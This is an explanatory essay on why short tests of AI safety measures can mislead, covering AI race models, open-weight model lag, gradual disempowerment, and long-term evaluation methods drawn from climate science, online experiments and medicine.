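Suppose the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *qe*. But if the team wins anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*, the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. Cutting stops paying when these balance:

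*qe*/μ = 1/*n*, so *q* = μ/(*en*).

If μ is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, more teams or more enmity mean fewer precautions.

A team that knows only its own capability, *c*, chooses a level of precautions *q* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins and takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up, Δ, allows, which is Δ/*e*, again up to 1.

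The formulas give these chances of disaster when *e* is 0.5. Dropping all precautions is worth as much as the entire range of capability when μ is 1, but capability matters more when μ is 5.

| What teams know | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 5 | 5 teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

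In this model, the danger is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but not when μ is 5 and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

An audit that publishes every company's progress would move the race from the middle row to the bottom row. With two teams, this lowers the danger from 56% to 42% when μ is 1 but raises it from 3% to 10% when μ is 5. Someone who assessed the audit assuming the companies' precautions stayed the same would miss both changes.

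Each team in the model makes one decision, and the calculation goes straight to the point where no team would gain by changing its decision. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might get there in steps, each cutting safety a little in response to the others, but the model can't show whether that would take a month or ten years.

Some evidence suggests that people behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of maximum private risk, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. This fits the behaviour of the model's weaker teams, although individuals in an experiment don't have a company's lawyers, investors or safety staff.

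### What later race models add

*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states instead of several identical teams. It examines how the risks they take depend on their relative knowledge, their enmity and how sharply safety trades off against performance. Because the model has only two actors, it can't show what happens when a third state joins or when companies within a state compete.

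Safety rules can also change how developers compete. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) studies a game in which one developer adapts a model that another has built. If a regulator sets a minimum level of safety below what the developers would reach without any rule, they already comply, so the rule would have no effect if their behaviour stayed fixed. But the developer that built the original model may change its strategy in response, and the final product can end up less safe than with no rule. This cannot happen if the minimum for the adapting developer is at or above the unregulated level. The theorem shows that harmful minimums exist in many such games, but not how often a real regulator would choose one.

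*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantitatively models a race among three AI labs. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make models more capable. A lab gains from finishing first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates.

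The racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on their research shares would extend the time to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. If every lab instead had to increase the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, but could still choose its speed, the chance would fall only to 53.6%.

A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common limit, because its rivals slow down only partly. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or speed limit. In the model, audits can lower risk by increasing safety effort, but they don't slow the race.

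The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to this model, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose that pace. The model therefore assumes that labs race this fast and estimates what a common rule would change. If the race would take less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of competition produces the assumed behaviour. Each lab picks one research share and keeps it throughout, so the model leaves out gradual reactions to rivals, and it also leaves out benefits to customers.

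Gan's model also shows where the formula R = *a* × *s* can fail. Some danger comes from creating a more capable AI system, and some builds up every month that a system is in use. Going slower means more months of use. Under Gan's main assumptions, the extra time for safety research more than makes up for this, but if all the danger came from use, slowing down could increase the danger.

The models also differ on the effect of information about capabilities. Gan describes work by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms find it harder to sustain a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race was safest when teams lacked this information. The results may differ because Armstrong's teams act only once, so they can't use information to check whether a rival is keeping to a slower pace. A regulator deciding whether to publish audit results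 therefore needs to know whether companies are trying to cooperate.

### A simulated market for AI tests

Tests can also change what companies build, because customers and investors look at the scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated six AI developers, an evaluator, the media, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. In the main runs, language models played the developers, the regulator and the funders, while fixed rules governed the customers and the media. The actors reacted at different speeds. In one run, a critical incident reduced the leading developer's market share by 36 percentage points in a single round, and the regulator ordered an audit five rounds later.

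The intervention the researchers studied in depth was keeping a benchmark's questions and weighting private so that developers couldn't tailor their models to it. They compared each benchmark's scores with how well the same models served the customers whose needs it most closely matched. When all 13 benchmarks went from public to private, the gap between score and satisfaction narrowed on 10 but widened on the three that covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gaps on those three widened in all 10 runs with language models.

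The simulation assumes that private benchmarks weight abilities slightly differently from public ones. In an invented example, a public medical benchmark is 80% knowledge and 20% reasoning, while the private version is 60% knowledge and 40% reasoning. A model that scores 50 for knowledge and 40 for reasoning gets 48 on the public version and 46 on the private one. Developers then work mainly on reasoning, because most benchmarks reward it. Once the model reaches 60 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning, it gets 64 on the public version and 68 on the private one. Making the benchmark private therefore lowers the model's score at first and raises it later, without changing how useful the model is to doctors.

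The timing of a simplified test therefore matters. Dave and colleagues got the right direction for all 13 benchmarks when they rescored the models' final abilities with public and private weights, but got three wrong when they used the starting abilities. In the runs where developers followed fixed rules, however, 93% to 96% of the change came from the scoring, and little came from developers reacting to privacy. The abilities drifted mostly for reasons unrelated to privacy.

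The simulation covers few other interventions. The researchers ran a small comparison of evaluators with conflicts of interest, and they only sketched how to study transparency rules and audits. Customer satisfaction also isn't the same as safety, and four of the 13 results would switch between narrowing and widening if the researchers counted only the customers who care most about safety. No developer can enter or leave the market, and the researchers chose the weights themselves. They write that the simulation "predicts no real market" and describe it as a source of hypotheses.

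### A pause that depended on rivals

A company can also withdraw an intervention because its competitors haven't followed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each required. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the policy included a commitment to pause development. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which implied a temporary pause in training if models advanced faster than Anthropic could meet its safety requirements.

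Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised to publish nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- The capability levels were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
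- The political climate had turned against regulation, and governments had acted slowly.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND, a research organisation, had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

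The pause commitment lasted about two and a half years, so it was a slow variable, and anyone who treated it as permanent would have overestimated its effect. The change was partly foreseeable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the update, points out that earlier versions of the policy allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

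Rivals' reactions also helped in some ways. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, which Anthropic says its policy encouraged. Anthropic also says the policy pushed it to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse. A forecast covering only Anthropic's own models would have missed the effect on other companies.

Anthropic changed the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so nobody found out what competitors would have done during a pause. Its explanation for the change also suits its commercial interest in continuing. In Gan's model, restraint isn't pointless, because rivals slow down somewhat when one lab holds back. But Gan warns that this depends on how the market rewards the winner and that rivals may not respond this way.

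### How long leading companies stay ahead

A commitment would not bind everyone even if every leading company kept it. People can download *open-weight* models and run them on their own computers, so the developer can't filter their requests or withdraw the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

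The lag depends on what the tester measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate of about three months in October 2025, and one of six to seven months for cyber abilities in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's index, its four-month lag could be closer to eight months.

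Suppose the leading companies install a perfect filter against requests to break into computers, and open models are six months behind. An attacker who can't get help from a leading model today can get it from an open one in six months. The filter will still block whatever new abilities the leading models have gained by then, so it remains useful, but it only delays attackers' access to each ability by six months. A prescribed test could correctly show that the filter blocks every request without showing that this protection is temporary.

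Whether the delay is long enough depends on how quickly defenders use it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model for cyber abilities, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

A pause by the leading companies could shrink their lead over open developers. If open developers kept going at the same pace, a four-month lead would be gone in four months. But if open developers depend on copying the leaders, they would slow down too, and the lead would last longer. Epoch's estimate of the lead comes from a period when both groups were advancing, so it can't show which would happen.

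More openness might reduce the pressure to race. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Real releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign rivals. A lag of a few months may therefore keep leading companies racing while still being short enough to weaken their safeguards.

### Losing influence gradually

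Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of their economies, governments and cultures through slow change, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

Companies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because companies and states need human work. In the United States, workers have received around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on close human oversight will lose to those that don't. Most income will then no longer go to workers, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens.

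Each loss of influence makes other losses harder to resist. For example, people might use the law to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on changing the law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually leave people unable to secure even basic necessities.

This harm could occur even if every AI system involved did exactly what its owner asked and passed every safety test. A coupled test in one office would also miss it, because that office might be better off after replacing its staff, and the harm comes from millions of such decisions together. Living standards might even rise for a while, so economic growth could hide it.

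This argument is based on incentives, and it doesn't establish how fast the process would go. The share of income that goes to workers can be measured, and a lasting fall in it would support an early step in the argument. That share has long been stable, which is some comfort, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left others to people, while AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work.

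Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their influence slipping may organise, strike or elect governments that restrict AI, and countries may adopt it at different speeds. People might also react to AI's expected effects before those effects arrive, just as a sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt change in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI.

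The objection identifies a real gap, but Kulveit and colleagues do address resistance, arguing that it will weaken as people become less necessary. A strike, for example, gives workers little power if AI can do their jobs. Jedlička uses historical comparisons mainly to illustrate possibilities, and the comparisons don't show that resistance would be strong enough.

A small invented model shows what the disagreement turns on. Let *L* be the share of their influence that people have lost. AI takes away another 3 percentage points a year, while pushback restores

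0.2 × *L* × (1 − *L*)

a year. The factor *L* reflects Jedlička's point that people react to what they are losing. The factor 1 − *L* reflects Kulveit and colleagues' point that people need some remaining influence for their reaction to work. Starting from no loss, *L* rises to about 18% and stays there, because pushback then restores 3 points a year.

If AI instead takes away 6 points a year, people keep losing influence, because pushback restores at most 5 points a year, when people have lost half their influence. If people saw the danger coming and pushed back 50% harder, they could restore up to 7.5 points a year, and the loss would settle at about 28%. Nobody has measured these rates for a real society. Pushback may also do harm. Jedlička expects that major social conflict could accompany the spread of AI.

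## How to check a simplified test against the full system

The filter example gives the long-run numbers, so it's easy to see where the prescribed test goes wrong. A real company would have only the test result of 0.8 harmful actions and would need a way to find out whether that figure will rise to 2.4. Climate scientists, advertisers and doctors have faced similar problems, and some found that a simplified test had led to the wrong conclusion.

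### Freeing one variable at a time

The most direct check is to run the same test twice, first with a variable held fixed and then with it free to respond. If the results agree, holding the variable fixed did little to distort them.

*Fundamental challenge in simulation and prediction of summer monsoon rainfall* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2005) did this for the Asian monsoon. Many forecasting centres predicted sea temperatures first and then fed them into an atmosphere model, which couldn't change them. To find the best this method could do, Wang and colleagues gave five atmosphere models the real sea temperatures from 1979 to 1998. In the El Niño region of the equatorial Pacific, each model's summer rainfall correlated with real rainfall at 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. In the western North Pacific, the models had almost no skill.

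The simulations also reversed the relationship between sea temperature and rain in the western North Pacific. Summers with warmer seas tend to have less rain there, with a correlation of −0.36, but in the models the correlation was +0.24. In monthly records, wet months tended to come before cooler water, while warm water had little effect on the next month's rain. This suggests that the atmosphere mainly drives sea temperature there, which the models couldn't reproduce because their sea temperatures were prescribed.

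To test this explanation, the researchers coupled an atmosphere model to an ocean model and ran the pair for 50 simulated years. They then reran the atmosphere model alone, with the sea temperatures from the coupled run as fixed inputs. Only the coupled run roughly reproduced the real pattern. The second run differed only in leaving out the rain's effect on the sea, so inaccurate sea temperatures can't explain its failure.

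Scripting the slow variable more realistically may not repair a prescribed test. Suppose a tester records how vigilance declined in a real office and copies that curve into the filter test. The curve would work if vigilance declines the same way whatever the filter does. But if vigilance depends on what the filter lets through, the curve will be wrong as soon as the tester tries a different filter.

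Prescribed sea temperatures still work where the ocean drives the weather, as Wang and colleagues point out. Coupled models also have errors of their own. Slides from the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) describe a comparison in which coupling improved the monsoon's rain band but made the simulated sea too cold. Some climate scientists therefore combine the two methods. *Impact of Regional SST Anomalies on the Indian Monsoon Response* (Douville, 2006) compared three sets of prescribed runs, which need less computing, with one coupled reference run. A safety tester could do the same by running many quick tests around one more demanding coupled trial.

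Freeing one variable at a time takes only six runs for five variables, including the run with everything fixed, but it misses the effects of combined changes. Suppose users learn to word their requests so that the filter removes only 3 of 10 harmful actions instead of 6. Then 7 reach the reviewer, and if the reviewer still catches 80%, 1.4 get through, 0.6 more than in the prescribed test. If only the reviewer's catch rate changes, falling to 40%, 1.6 more get through. Adding both increases to the original 0.8 gives 3.0, but when both changes happen together, 4.2 get through. Testing every combination of five variables takes 32 runs, so it makes sense to free only the two or three most important ones together.

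Research on fair lending made this move from fixed surroundings to ones that respond to decisions. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modelled credit scores that rise after a borrower repays a loan and fall after a default. They showed that common fairness rules can then lower the average score of the group they are meant to help, even where maximising profit alone would not.

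Suppose a repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and a default lowers it by 100, so lending raises the average score only if more than two thirds of borrowers repay. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan will lend only to people who are at least 80% likely to repay, and their scores rise on average. If a rule requiring equal approval rates makes the bank also lend to people who are 60% likely to repay, their scores change by 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10 points on average. A test that counted only approvals would miss this drop and show the rule working perfectly.

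Liu and colleagues followed the scores for one step. In *Fairness Is Not Static*, D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) simulated many rounds of lending, college admissions and attention allocation, and found that a single step could also give an incomplete picture. The theory of performative prediction extended the idea to any model that changes its own data. Most of this work consists of equations and simulations, so it shows that a fairness rule can backfire but not how often this has happened.

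### Running a small sample for longer

If nobody knows how a slow variable responds, simulating it won't help, and the tester has to wait for it to change. Waiting is easier if only a few people take part. It is harder to separate the slow change from everything else that happens in the meantime.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google solved this problem when it studied whether people learn to ignore advertisements on its search pages. A long-term group saw a changed set of ads for months. Each day, Google also showed the changed ads to a new random group of users who normally saw the old ads, for that day only. On any given day, both groups got the same treatment in the same season from the same software, so if the long-term group clicked less, the cause had to be its earlier exposure.

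In the filter example's notation, this design measures H(1, *y*₁) − H(1, *y*₀), the effect through the slow variable. A company could compare reviewers who have had the filter for months with reviewers who normally work without it but get it for one day. In the long run, the first group would let 2.4 harmful actions through and the second would let 0.8 through.

Google also compared users after an experiment, when everyone was back on the old ads. The same comparison here would mean switching the filter off for everyone. All 10 harmful actions would then reach the reviewers, and those who had relaxed would let 6 through, while the others would let 2 through. The gap of 4 is due to lost vigilance, but it is larger than the gap while the filter is on, which is 1.6. Letting extra harmful actions through would also be dangerous, so the company would have to plant harmless imitations instead.

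Google tracked the effects of ten changes to how many ads it showed and how it ranked them. After each change, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, like the reviewer's vigilance in the eight-week example. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) attribute this to the quality of the ads that people had already seen or clicked. The effect was strong on smartphones, where Google cut the number of ads by about half over two years. The researchers report that the cut was good for both the business and users, although showing more ads might have looked better in a short test.

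Each study usually took about three months, so even Google had few results to learn from. The one-day group also needs a large pool of people who rarely see the new version, which a company with ten reviewers doesn't have. Because Google randomised users, its experiments couldn't show how advertisers reacted.

Short tests of online products seem to get the direction of an effect right most of the time. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, summarise a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of the experts didn't consider reversals between short-run and long-run effects a common problem. Changes in the size of an effect were more common. At Pinterest, for example, a notification badge raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later.

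However, reversals were more likely when a platform changed how it judged the quality of content, which is close to what a safety filter does. Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users. The terms against clickbait and ad farms had the most effect. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years, they were less active overall than everyone else. YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower and lost 0.5% of watch time in three weeks, but after three months watch time was higher than in the comparison group.

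These examples measure product use, so they don't show how often safety measures backfire, but they suggest that a short test can exaggerate the commercial cost of removing bad content. Sigerson and colleagues also admit that there is little public, systematic evidence on reversals, partly because long experiments are expensive and platforms save them for major changes.

### Randomising whole teams

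An experiment that gives the filter to half the reviewers in an office can mislead if reviewers copy each other. Suppose having the filter lowers a reviewer's catch rate by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that as colleagues relax, everyone's catch rate falls by up to 20 more points, in proportion to the share of reviewers who have the filter.

| Who has the filter | Catch rate of reviewers with it | Catch rate of reviewers without it |
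|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 80% |
| Half the office | 60% | 70% |
| Everyone | 50% | – |

In the half-and-half office, the gap is only 10 points, because the reviewers without the filter have relaxed too. If the company gives everyone the filter, the catch rate will fall to 50% and 2 harmful actions will get through, as many as with no filter. Based on the half-and-half office, the company might instead conclude that the catch rate will settle at 70% and that 1.2 will get through.

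Randomising whole offices shows the full 30-point fall. Including some offices where half the reviewers have the filter shows how much of the fall spreads between colleagues. Reviewers without the filter catch 70% in those offices, compared with 80% in offices where nobody has it.

This design needs more people, because colleagues resemble each other and so provide less information than the same number of strangers. If each office has *m* reviewers and a share ρ of the variation in catch rates lies between offices, *n* reviewers are worth about

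*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 40 offices of ten and a ρ of 0.2, the 400 reviewers count as about 143. A company with three offices can't run this experiment at all. Nor will it detect anything that spreads to every office, such as a trick for getting past the filter that users share online.

### Keeping a comparison group after release

Companies often release a product in stages. If a company randomly chooses which offices get the filter first and leaves a few without it for a year, it can measure the full effect, including feedback that nobody anticipated. The comparison also removes drift from other causes, such as a long winter that makes reviewers in both groups less vigilant.

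Facebook kept a random group of users without ads for years. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) measured how much 53,083 users valued Facebook, and found no significant difference between people with and without ads after a nine-year experiment. A long comparison doesn't always uncover a hidden harm. The researchers hadn't set up the experiment; Collis says in slides on the work that they had "stumbled upon" a comparison group already in Facebook's testing system.

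Measuring rare harms requires large groups. Distinguishing a rate of 2.4 harmful actions per 1,000 from a rate of 2 per 1,000 takes about 110,000 actions in each group, if the difference is to be twice the typical chance variation. A group of ten offices that each handle 1,000 actions a week would need 11 weeks, starting after vigilance has settled, and longer if the offices differ a lot.

Withholding a filter for a year leaves some people without protection, and nobody should do it if the filter is likely to prevent deaths. A company can instead compare two versions of the filter, limit the comparison to low-risk work, or agree in advance to stop once the difference passes a certain size. Running two versions of a product also takes engineering work. Developers usually keep updating a safeguard, so after a year the comparison may measure a series of filters and be of little use for judging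 the latest one.

### When an early measurement can replace a late one

Waiting would be unnecessary if a measurement from the first week reliably predicted the long-term result. A short-term measurement used this way is called a *surrogate*. Medicine has a famous example of a surrogate that failed.

After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saves lives. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients first tried the drugs, and a drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). The researchers then randomly assigned those patients to the drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients on the drugs encainide and flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The researchers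 stopped that part of the trial.

In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died, as Journal Watch (1991) reports. The extra beats predicted death well and the drugs suppressed them well, so the drugs must have raised the risk of death in some other way. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), says the mechanism was unknown. It also found no difference between the groups in fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems, so recording more of these early signs would not have given a warning.

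People can also read too much into a failure. The 2026 review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly applied CAST's result to patients with heart conditions the trial hadn't studied.

The condition that a surrogate has to meet goes back to the statistician Ross Prentice in 1989. Let *S* be the surrogate, *F* the long-term outcome and *u* the intervention. Then

P(*F* | *S*, *u*) = P(*F* | *S*).

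In words, once you know the surrogate, knowing whether the intervention was present tells you nothing more about the long-term outcome.

The surrogate "harmful actions let through in week one" fails this condition. With the filter, vigilance starts at 80% and begins to fall, so about 1 harmful action per 1,000 gets through in the first week. In another office with no filter, an exceptionally careful reviewer catches 90% of the 10 harmful actions, so 1 gets through there too. The surrogate is the same in both offices, but in the long run 2.4 get through in the office with the filter and 1 in the office without it, so predicting the long-run result still requires knowing whether an office has the filter.

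It also gets the sign of the filter's effect wrong. In the original office, the filter cuts the week-one count from 2 to about 1 but raises the long-run count from 2 to 2.4. Statisticians call this a *surrogate paradox*.

Adding a measure of vigilance can repair the surrogate, but a single reading isn't enough, because a catch rate of 80% could be stable or about to fall. Suppose the company measures the catch rate at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks, and calls the results *v*₀, *v*₂ and *v*₄. If the catch rate approaches its final level *v* along an exponential curve, its distance from *v* shrinks by the same factor in each fortnight:

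(*v*₂ − *v*) / (*v*₀ − *v*) = (*v*₄ − *v*) / (*v*₂ − *v*), so *v* = (*v*₀*v*₄ − *v*₂²) / (*v*₀ + *v*₄ − 2*v*₂).

In the eight-week example, the readings are 80%, 64.3% and 54.7%, which give a final catch rate of 40%. The company also counts 4 harmful actions reaching the reviewer, so after four weeks it can predict that 2.4 will get through in the long run. An office with no filter but a safer agent might have the same 4 harmful actions and the same three readings. Its forecast would be the same, so knowing about the filter no longer improves the prediction.

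The repair is sensitive to measurement errors, though. If the company measured 57% at week four instead of 54.7%, it would predict a final catch rate of 51%, with slightly fewer than 2 harmful actions getting through. It would then wrongly conclude that the filter was harmless. The formula also assumes that the decline continues along the same curve.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) separates two ways a surrogate can fail. First, the intervention may affect the outcome by a route the surrogate doesn't capture. For example, the company may trust the filter and give its agent riskier work six months later. Second, something hidden may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose careful managers hire vigilant reviewers and also limit what the agent can access. In past records, offices with vigilant reviewers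 would have much less harm, but partly because their managers limited the agent's access. Training reviewers alone would therefore reduce harm by less than the records suggest.

### The surrogate index

No single early measurement is likely to capture every route, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, proposed combining several. The method has three steps:

1. In past data that include both early measurements and long-term outcomes, fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the measurements. Its prediction is the *surrogate index*.
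2. Run a short randomised experiment and calculate the index for everyone in it.
3. Take the difference between the average index with the intervention and the average without it. This is the estimated long-term effect.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three requirements for a correct estimate: the short experiment must be properly randomised, the early measurements must together meet Prentice's condition, and the relationship between measurements and outcome must be the same in the past data as in the new experiment. An AI company could easily violate the third requirement, because data from reviewers who supervised an older agent may not apply to a new one whose mistakes are harder to spot.

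Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California. Data from the first six quarters would have let them estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with a standard error (the typical size of chance error) 35% smaller than if they had waited the full nine years. Waiting can give a less precise estimate because much of what happens to someone in nine years has nothing to do with the training.

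Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested the method on a larger scale in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, using 1,098 variants from 200 Netflix experiments on personalising its service. They compared an index based on 14 days of data with effects measured over 63 days, and report that the statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds. Always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right for about 79% of the 63-day results. The index found no significant effect in about 86.5% of cases, 7.5 points more, so the index and the 63-day results could have agreed in at most about 92.5% of cases. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, which makes agreement more likely.

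If Netflix had launched every variant with a significant benefit on the index, 79% of those variants would also have passed the 63-day test. Netflix would have launched 65% of all the variants that passed. Zhang and colleagues consider this a good trade, because a company that tests faster can try more ideas. For safety, it matters more that the index never recommended a variant that turned out to be significantly harmful. But this result covers two months of viewing habits, which is too short for many of the changes that worry AI evaluators.

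Some evidence covers longer periods. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) checked an index against revenue 18 months later. After the first month, the researchers couldn't distinguish the index's estimates from the real effect. Choosing whom to target by short-term revenue alone did not detectably beat existing practice. But Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora in which estimates from non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

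The workshop's experts found that the simplest surrogate, an early reading of the long-term measure itself, is often at least as good as an elaborate index. Using an early reading suits products whose effects rarely reverse. In the filter example, however, the early reading is the number of harmful actions let through in week one, and that surrogate fails. Before relying on an early reading, an evaluator needs some reason to believe that the intervention won't change people's behaviour later.

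### Comparing test scores with outcomes across many interventions

An evaluator who has tested many interventions and followed them all up can check, without relying on theory, whether those with better test scores also had better results. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix did this with 123 past experiments. The researchers estimated how much Netflix's main long-term measure would have gained if the company had always followed each of several launch rules. A new early measure did better than the old one, and Netflix adopted it.

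This can go wrong if the same people provide both the early score and the later outcome. Suppose a company tries 50 filters that all do nothing. By luck, some will be tested in offices with unusually careful reviewers, who let less harm through in both week one and month six. The early scores will then seem to predict the later outcomes. Sigerson and colleagues recommend splitting each experiment in two and taking the early score from one half and the later outcome from the other, so that luck in one half doesn't affect the other.

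Another problem is that companies stop experiments that go badly. Most experiments that run long enough to produce a long-term result looked good or unremarkable, so long-term data is scarcest for harmful interventions.

A relationship found in one kind of experiment may not hold in another. For example, a rule learned from experiments on notifications can mislead someone who applies it to ranking. The relationship can also break once people start to aim for the early score. One expert gave the example of a platform that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, so it starts sending a notification every seven days. Similarly, if a company pays reviewers for catching planted actions, they may learn to recognise the planted ones and miss the rest.

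The main obstacle for AI safety is that few interventions have both a test score and a long-term outcome. A combined formula needs at least as many long experiments as it has components. Many online platforms don't have enough long experiments, even though large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year.

### A procedure for evaluators

Some of these methods take far more resources than others, so it is best to start with the least demanding ones and stop once the decision is clear.

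1. *State the decision.* Write down which result would change it, and whether that depends on the size of the effect or only on its sign.
2. *List what the test holds fixed.* For each item, ask whether the intervention could move it and whether harm depends on it. Leave out any item for which either answer is clearly no.
3. *Try the worst case.* Set the remaining variables to their worst plausible levels and repeat the test. If the intervention still looks good enough, stop here.
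4. *Free the variables one at a time.* Then free the most important ones together. OpenAI's split of its forecasting errors into those from the simulated setting and those from the conversations also changed one thing at a time.
5. *Choose early measurements for every route to harm.* For the filter, these would include how many harmful actions reach the reviewer, several readings of the catch rate, and how risky the agent's work is.
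6. *Write down a forecast.* State the long-term outcome, the date on which someone will measure it, and the result that would count as a failure.
7. *Release in random order.* Use whole teams if people influence each other, and keep a comparison group if that is ethical.
8. *Compare the forecast with the outcome.* If they differ, compare long-term users with people who get the intervention for one day, to find out whether people have changed.
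9. *Reuse the shortcut only for similar interventions.* Repeat the long check from time to time, because people and AI systems will have changed since the last one.

The third step isn't enough for the filter, because the worst-case bound is too loose. The three readings of the catch rate in the fifth step would give the first sign of a problem, about four weeks after installation. The comparison group could confirm the problem months later.

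### When there is no long-term result to compare with

There may be no long-term record of a new intervention or of anything similar. A long simulation can suggest what to look for, but its designers may have chosen the wrong rules for how people and agents change.

The evaluator can still report a range of possible long-term effects. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) works out this range when nobody knows how strongly the intervention and the outcome remain linked after accounting for the surrogate. A much simpler version works for the filter. The week-one count falls from 2 to about 1, which suggests an effect of −1. If the filter could also change long-run harm by up to *d* in ways the early count doesn't show, the effect lies between −1 − *d* and −1 + *d*. The filter is certain to help only if *d* is less than 1.

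Each percentage point off the catch rate adds 0.04 harmful actions, so a *d* of 1 corresponds to a loss of 25 points. The testers in Anthropic's study of planted commands lost about 12 points within a session, from a much lower starting level, so the company can't rule out that its reviewers would lose 25 points over several months.

The company could then install the filter for a month, measure the catch rate every week, and remove the filter if the rate falls below 60%. This is safe only if removing the filter undoes the damage. If the reviewers have become careless and stay that way, all 10 harmful actions will reach them once the filter is gone, so the company will need to retrain them before removing it.

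A law or an industry-wide pause is harder to check because it may leave no similar company outside it to compare against. A government could use a lottery to choose which companies face an audit rule a year before the others. But there are only a handful of leading AI companies, and they all watch each other. Even with a lottery, the two groups could differ a lot by chance, and the companies still waiting would probably change their plans as soon as they heard about the rule.

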